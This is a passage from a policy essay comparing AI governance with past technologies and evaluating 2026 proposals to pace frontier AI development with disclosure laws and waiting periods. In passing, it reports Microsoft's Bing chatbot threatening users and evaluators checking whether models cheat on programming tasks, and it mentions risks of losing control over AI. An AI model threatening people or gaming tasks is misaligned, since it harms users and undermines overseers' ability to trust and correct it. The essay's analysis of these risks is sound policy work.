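The recombinant DNA case also hints that general discussion can help before anyone has a particular technology in mind. Grace found no evidence that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA many years ahead, but biologists were already reading about the ethics of genetic engineering. In 1970 Maxine Singer invited Berg and the bioethicist Leon Kass to dinner. Kass later sent recommendations, including writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems. In 1973 Singer co-wrote the public letter that led to the pause in research. It is unclear whether Kass's advice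 influenced her.

### Six ways to compare a case with AI

To choose relevant cases, Grace talked to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about what made preparing for AI look unpromising. This led to six criteria:

- Novelty: the problem is unlike earlier ones.
- Low scientific concern: eminent scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the reasoning is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
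- Narrow solution: the response is of little use if the problem never appears.
- Low feedback: people get one attempt, with few chances to learn from mistakes.
- Early action: work begins at least 15 years before the expected event.

AI Impacts later applied the same criteria to early efforts against nuclear weapons. A past effort that met all six and still succeeded would be encouraging for people preparing for AI. In the table, the nuclear ratings follow AI Impacts and the recombinant DNA ratings mostly follow Grace. The ratings for ozone and mirror bacteria come from applying the same definitions to their histories.

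| Criterion | Szilárd's patent, 1934 | CFCs and ozone, from 1974 | Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1975 | Mirror bacteria, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Partly: aircraft exhaust posed a similar threat | Partly: natural germs posed similar risks | Mostly: introduced species are a partial precedent |
| Low scientific concern | Yes | Only at first | No | No |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Simple for the basic cycle, complex for the amount of loss | Yes | Yes |
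| Narrow solution | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mostly |
| Low feedback | Yes | No | At first, until tests on mice | Yes: the obvious test would create the danger |
| Early action | Perhaps | Yes, for most of the predicted damage | No | Perhaps |

Szilárd's patent fits the criteria best but achieved little, while the work on ozone and recombinant DNA fits them less well and achieved more. Berger's doubts would lead us to expect this pattern, but with so few cases it could easily be chance. The work on mirror bacteria will be a useful test because it meets most of the criteria, although it may be decades before anyone can say whether it succeeded.

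AI itself fits the criteria less well than it did when Grace wrote in 2015. AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce its risks then, but some of the most eminent now do. They can also learn from tests on working models, and many forecasts put AGI less than 15 years away. Preparing for AI has therefore become more like Asilomar. The feared outcomes are still less familiar than those considered at Asilomar, because doctors knew roughly how to deal with a new disease, but nobody has experience of complete unemployment or government by machines.

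*Analysis of key AI analogies* argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the more than 50 characteristics that matter for governing it. This is probably true, but a precedent can still be useful if it resembles AI in the characteristics that a particular lesson depends on. For example, governments designed the Montreal Protocol so that they could tighten it as the evidence changed. An AI treaty could use the same provision if evidence about AI is likely to change.

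### Whether AI has anything like the energy in an atom

Physicists and chemists could often measure a quantity that let them estimate how large an effect might be before they understood the mechanism. The heat from radium showed how much energy atoms contain, and Crookes knew how much nitrate it took to grow an extra bushel of wheat. AI researchers may not have a comparable quantity to measure.

The nearest equivalent for AI may be the power consumption of the human brain, about 20 watts. If machines could match the brain's efficiency, a data centre drawing one gigawatt could run the equivalent of 50 million human minds. Like the heat of radium, this figure comes from measuring something in nature, and we can't learn from it how or when people could reproduce what was measured. Philosophers such as John Searle have also argued that intelligence like ours may need biology. And while the energy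 in a bomb is enough by itself to destroy a city, the effect of 50 million extra minds would depend on what they did.

Physics also limits computing. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. A computer running on one kilowatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second. This limit applies to conventional computers of any design, but it is so far above what current chips can do that it rules out very little.

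Computing power is a more practical candidate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Also, once a trained model's weights are public, other people can use them without repeating the training, and uranium has no equivalent of this.

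Another difficulty is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard keeps falling, whereas the critical mass of a bare ball of uranium-235 stays at about 46 kilograms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a sixty-fourth in four years. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Four years later, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, well below the threshold.

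Measures of what models can do are closer to what matters for society. In 2025 METR compared models with skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It measured each task's length by how long people took, and found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Economists can use this measure because it is in hours of skilled work. But a success rate of one half is too low for most jobs, and software is easier to check than most work. METR can also test a model only after someone has built it, and extending the trend gives a forecast rather than a limit.

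AI is therefore more like the biological cases, which also lacked a quantity like energy per atom. The scientists who studied mirror bacteria could explain why the bacteria might spread but could not say how fast. People who give early warnings about AI will probably also be better at identifying kinds of harm than at estimating their size.

### What nuclear history can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, and governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post adds that the American government controlled the Manhattan Project, while its current AI programme relies on technology companies.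 *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the comparison raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

Critics overstate one difference between nuclear technology and AI when they say that only nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Governments had to negotiate it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, even when others would have been more reliable.

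Hatz replies to the critics that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the likeness isn't close. It supplies ideas to adapt. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based a proposal on mutual assured destruction, in which rival countries would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could sabotage the others' AI projects. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because the United States once seriously offered to put dangerous nuclear work under international control.

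A historical case can help get a radical idea discussed even if it has little in common with AI, but that proves little, since politicians can seriously consider a plan that would never work. A case used as a warning needs a closer resemblance. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. Nuclear history therefore supports both pessimism and optimism about an AI treaty. Choosing between them requires knowing how the United States and China see their own positions now.

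The review also has a sampling problem. Hatz excluded works that examined nuclear history in too little depth or made no recommendations for AI. Scholars who had considered the comparison and found it useless were therefore less likely to be among the 43, although Hatz does cite several critics.

### Whether history makes advanced AI inevitable

Some people use the history of technology to argue that AI is bound to transform society. Fisher and Severini reply in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such arguments depend more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. One of their early examples is the historian Henry Adams, who predicted in 1909, based on the growth of coal production, that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

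They also discuss a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil, who thinks that technological progress as a whole is exponential, and Theodore Modis, who thinks that it follows an S-curve and will level off. A common equation for an S-curve is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the quantity that is growing, r is its early growth rate and K is its ceiling. When N is 5 per cent of K, it grows only 5 per cent more slowly than it would without a ceiling, so it is hard to tell from early data which curve is right. Assuming a ceiling can also lead to mistakes. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but it has since reached about 92 per cent in the United States.

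Fisher and Severini worry most that belief in inevitability will be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that expect a rival to build AGI have a reason to build it first. The Manhattan Project supports this worry, since fear of a German bomb helped produce an American one. Comparing AI with the bomb could therefore encourage a race. But belief alone is not enough, since Drexler thought molecular assemblers were inevitable and 40 years later nobody has built one.

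The main questions in this debate may never have full answers, but evidence can still narrow the disagreement. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that where there is no good measure of success, AI has to learn from what people do and so will not outperform them. AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Acemoglu's argument may still hold, because nobody can check a management decision the way mathematicians can check a proof. Economists can test his argument by studying how firms perform when AI makes more of their decisions.

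### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar. It produced 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the conference repeated the main fault of the one in 1975, when the people developing a technology decided which questions to discuss and left the public to accept their answers. They think the problem was worse in 2017 because the organisers had financial interests in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 conference.

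Some of the original organisers had doubts about using Asilomar as a model. Many of them attended a meeting in 2000, where participants agreed that the approach no longer suited biotechnology because opinions had become polarised and scientists had commercial interests. In 2008 Berg urged publicly funded scientists to work with the public early. He warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

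The history of recombinant DNA gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. But the guidelines let companies keep developing products. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused.

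Blue and Hogan also object that the 2017 conference concentrated on distant dangers and neglected existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. They acknowledge that this differed from 1975, when critics complained that scientists considered only the experiments they wanted to do next. Inviting a wider range of people might have produced a better balance, but would have made agreement harder, as Berg and David Baltimore said about their own meeting.

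A more serious weakness is that the principles are vague. One is that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", which is too general for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it. The scientists in 1975 had little theory of the risk but could write specific rules because they knew which experiments they wanted to do, whereas the participants in 2017 were writing partly about machines that did not exist. AI developers can now be more specific, because they have working models to test and can say in advance which results would make them stop.

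## How much evidence should come before action on AI

Researchers can test a model without a theory of how it works, and most of the dispute over AI policy is about how much evidence of this kind governments need before they act. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) reviewed the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the help of more than 100 experts. They describe an *evidence dilemma*, in which AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks builds up slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur in the meantime. As the Australian government notes in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they think AI progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

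How much evidence should come before action is a separate question from whether theory should come before impact analysis. Evidence can be a test result, a survey or a count of accidents, and people can collect it without being able to explain why a model behaves as it does. The action in question is also binding rules rather than studies, so someone can want impact analysis now and still want strong evidence before any new law.

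A theory would still help, mainly by keeping evidence useful for longer. Test results apply to the model tested, so unless researchers can derive how the next model will differ, they have to collect much of the evidence again after each release.

### Rules that produce evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. He wanted the state's approach to be based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased.

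Part of the bias in the evidence comes from companies, which choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly measure how capable it is. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986. If one flight in ten ended in disaster, a shuttle would still complete nine flights in a row 39 per cent of the time.

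Casper and colleagues also warn that companies can demand more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer in their British study were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year a cancer doctor still told Congress to do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence". Biologists did not show until 1996 how a chemical in smoke damages a gene that protects against lung tumours. A government that insisted on knowing this mechanism before acting would have waited 46 years after Doll and Hill's report.

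The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Exxon's own scientists had been predicting global warming since the late 1970s, and Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the company's projections had been accurate.

Tobacco gives Casper and colleagues' argument less support than it seems to, because by 1965 the evidence against smoking was strong enough that anyone who honestly applied a high standard would have acted. Climate change supports their argument better, because in 1990 scientists had predicted the warming from physics but could not yet confidently attribute what they measured to human activity. The early limits on CFCs support it better still, because governments adopted them before anyone had observed ozone loss. But all these warnings proved correct, and the companies' bad motives do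 not show that governments should act on every warning with equally little evidence behind it.

Casper and colleagues' proposal depends less on history. They accept that poor understanding of AI can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. But they think poor understanding is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which governs how developers work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They list 15 goals for AI regulation, such as registering the largest models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

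Some of the rules would counteract a legal incentive to stay ignorant. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. If every developer had to keep such records, courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals.

An example with invented numbers shows why a process rule can need less evidence. Suppose a strict rule costs society 50 and prevents 100 worth of harm if a suspected risk is real. It is worth adopting only if the risk is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. A reporting rule costs 2. If the risk is real, there is an even chance that the reports reveal it in time for the government to adopt the strict rule, which then gains 50. If p is the probability that the risk is real, the reporting rule is worth, on average,

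p × 0.5 × 50 − 2 = 25p − 2

This is positive whenever p is above 8 per cent. If the reports had only a one in ten chance of revealing a real risk, p would have to be above 40 per cent, so the case for process rules depends on how informative the reports are.

Reports can be expensive and uninformative. A 2010 US law made companies investigate whether minerals in their products were funding war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Regulators expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially, but government auditors found that most of the companies that investigated in 2014 could not tell where their minerals came from. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration, which requires a form and a few facts, but less plausible for a full risk assessment of a model that nobody understands well.

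### Following the evidence and preparing for surprises

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 other researchers argued that policy should follow evidence and also help to produce it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. These measures overlap heavily with the 15 goals. Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier statement by many of the same people as "unworkably vague" and complained that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed business interests. The 2025 version was more specific and listed such interests.

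Bommasani's group gave more weight than Casper's did to *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a criminal can find the same instructions online, restricting a model achieves little. They also wanted governments to favour measures supported by good evidence. For example, companies that sell biological materials can check their customers, which makes biological weapons harder to build whether or not AI supplied the design.

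This approach suits harms that start small. Criminals were already using cloned voices for fraud in 2025, and governments can tighten the rules as cases multiply. But the evidence for loss of control over AI was only partial, and the first conclusive evidence might be the disaster itself. Bommasani's group wanted more research on such risks, but had no rule for what to do while the results remained unclear. Marginal risk can also rise unnoticed if regulators compare each model only with the one before. If each release makes an attack 5 per cent more likely than the one before, no single release seems important, but after 20 releases an attack is more than two and a half times as likely. Regulators can catch this increase by comparing every model with the same baseline.

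Arvind Narayanan, one of the 20, had already given a reason to expect more time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but only as people and firms learned to use them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this view for more capable AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years unless people find better ways to run them.

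Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks. Much of this work can be justified with little evidence about AI. Repairing insecure software protects a hospital from human hackers as well as from AI, so the money is well spent even if the worst predictions about AI are wrong. The forecasting record also supports Kapoor and colleagues on the economy, where AI's effects have come more slowly than its abilities.

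However, slow institutions offer little protection against criminals and do little to slow research inside AI companies, where it needs no clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously and have begun to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by AI agents. This is evidence about present agents, but better ones may arrive before hospitals and power companies have replaced their old software. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can "buy valuable time", so their position is compatible with some restraint on developers.

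### Deciding in steps

Several scholars have tried to design arrangements that don't require anyone to pick a single moment when there is enough evidence. In 2002 David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, proposed *real-time technology assessment*. Social scientists would join a research programme at the start, study similar technologies from the past, track funding and find out what scientists and the public expected. They would report their findings while researchers were still choosing what to do next.

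The next step in such an assessment is for the researchers to change course because of a finding. Erik Fisher, who spent long periods in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, reported that regular questions about the engineers' choices led them to change some experiments and safety practices. But researchers can ignore the questions, and a laboratory can't control what a competitor builds or how customers use a product.

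Guston later developed *anticipatory governance* at Arizona State University, which housed one of the two centres on nanotechnology in society that the US government funded in 2005. This approach means building society's ability to manage new technologies while that is still possible, by imagining several plausible futures, consulting the public and bringing social scientists into laboratories. Guston compares this to exercise, since people who lift weights don't need to know what they will later have to carry. In 2008 the centre helped organise discussions of human enhancement among 74 citizens at six sites across the country.

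Anticipatory governance sets no fixed point at which someone must act. Its supporters hope that officials and scientists with practice in thinking ahead will notice a problem sooner and respond better. This makes it hard to tell whether the practice has worked, and nobody has to act on the result. For example, no agency had to answer the recommendations that citizens made in 2008.

In an *if-then commitment*, a company or government promises to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or finding appears. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer might promise not to release such a model until the developer could reliably prevent that use, and to delay development if necessary. Unlike the "if and then" arguments that Alfred Nordmann criticised,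 a commitment of this kind requires no burdensome action before the "if" comes true, apart from testing for it. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about whether AI will ever be that dangerous.

If safeguards are triggered by a test for dangerous capabilities, their effectiveness depends on the test's reliability. If a test detects a dangerous capability 90 per cent of the time and developers apply it to ten dangerous models, there is a 65 per cent chance that it will miss at least one, assuming independent errors. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold for action. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could neither show nor rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with dangerous weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

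A company may also weaken its promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to say so publicly. Even with those conditions, one careless developer could lead others to lower their standards, which is a reason to put the commitments into law.

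### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts, all of whom later joined Bommasani's group, to lead a study of what California should do instead. They recommended more transparency, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

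From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Casper's and Bommasani's groups disagree about how much evidence should come before strong restrictions, but both favour disclosure laws of this kind.

Neither state sets a general standard for how safe a model has to be. But SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes an if-then commitment in the framework partly enforceable. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

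These laws will produce more evidence about sudden disasters than about gradual change. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that slowly lowered the wages of a million office workers would not meet that definition. Economists studying such effects will still depend on surveys and on whatever companies choose to share about how people use their models.

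### Proposals to slow the leading developers

Some of the people building AI think disclosure is no longer enough. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures and refers to "the option to buy time". They asked for the means to slow down later, which has option value even if nobody uses it.

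In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

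The most unusual proposal would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The title refers to a separate delay. Anthropic has put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January.

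David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports him if the rules cover every company. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one with sales of $100 million.

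A revenue threshold like New York's would remove most of that problem, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier models. But exempting small developers leaves a gap because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, people can download and alter smaller models that have few safeguards. Sacks has identified a real conflict between protecting competition and covering every dangerous system, but that conflict is a better argument for deciding carefully which systems the rules cover than for having no rules.

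Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, a court decides after the harm has happened, when there is usually more evidence. The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand, but less so when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants both regulation and liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit just because it had obeyed the regulations.

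Another question is who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reasons to favour rules that preserve its lead, and investors may press it to end a voluntary wait early. Legislation would deal with the pressure from investors, but by early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

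### Whether the waits are long enough

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates how much Anthropic's measures and the proposed law would delay more powerful AI. It estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay in capabilities.

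Waiting periods have more effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland made the other estimates in the table, assuming that developers apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Length of the wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
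|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are limited because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker. In September Amodei hoped pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". By this estimate, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. All these figures come from versions of one model of how AI research speeds up, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

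Whether the time is sufficient depends on what people want to find out. Evaluators can check within days whether a model is good at hacking or cheats on programming tasks. Rare failures take longer. If a serious failure happens on average once every T days of testing, the chance of seeing at least one in t days is

1 − e^(−t/T)

If T is 60 days, evaluators have a 21 per cent chance of seeing the failure within 14 days, 63 per cent within 60 days and 78 per cent within 90. They would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance. They can shorten the wait by running many tests at once, but not if the failure appears only after a single copy has been working for months.

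A related proposal on the LessWrong forum, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would bar a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until at least ten days after registering it with an auditor. The period might rise to 90 days, because problems that involve groups of AI agents, long tasks or memory are harder to find in a short time.

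Faster research also makes a fixed wait less useful. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. At double speed, a company makes as much progress during a 60-day wait as it once made in 120 days, so evaluators would need to work twice as fast to keep up. Lifland wants a slowdown lasting many years and thinks this would probably require an agreement with China.

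None of these waits is long enough to study most effects on society. The genome project's ethics programme funded trials of cystic fibrosis testing that took about six years to produce advice on who should be offered the test. A change in wages may take several quarters to show up in official statistics. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a model to build better ones, so a company could still sell the model in the meantime. People would learn something about its effects from 90 days of sales, but little about its effects on careers or schools.

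Ninety days might be enough to carry out a study if economists had already chosen the firms, collected figures from before the model's release and agreed with the government on which results would justify a longer wait. Anthropic has not yet set a condition that precise for extending its training delay. Amodei's stated condition is "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).
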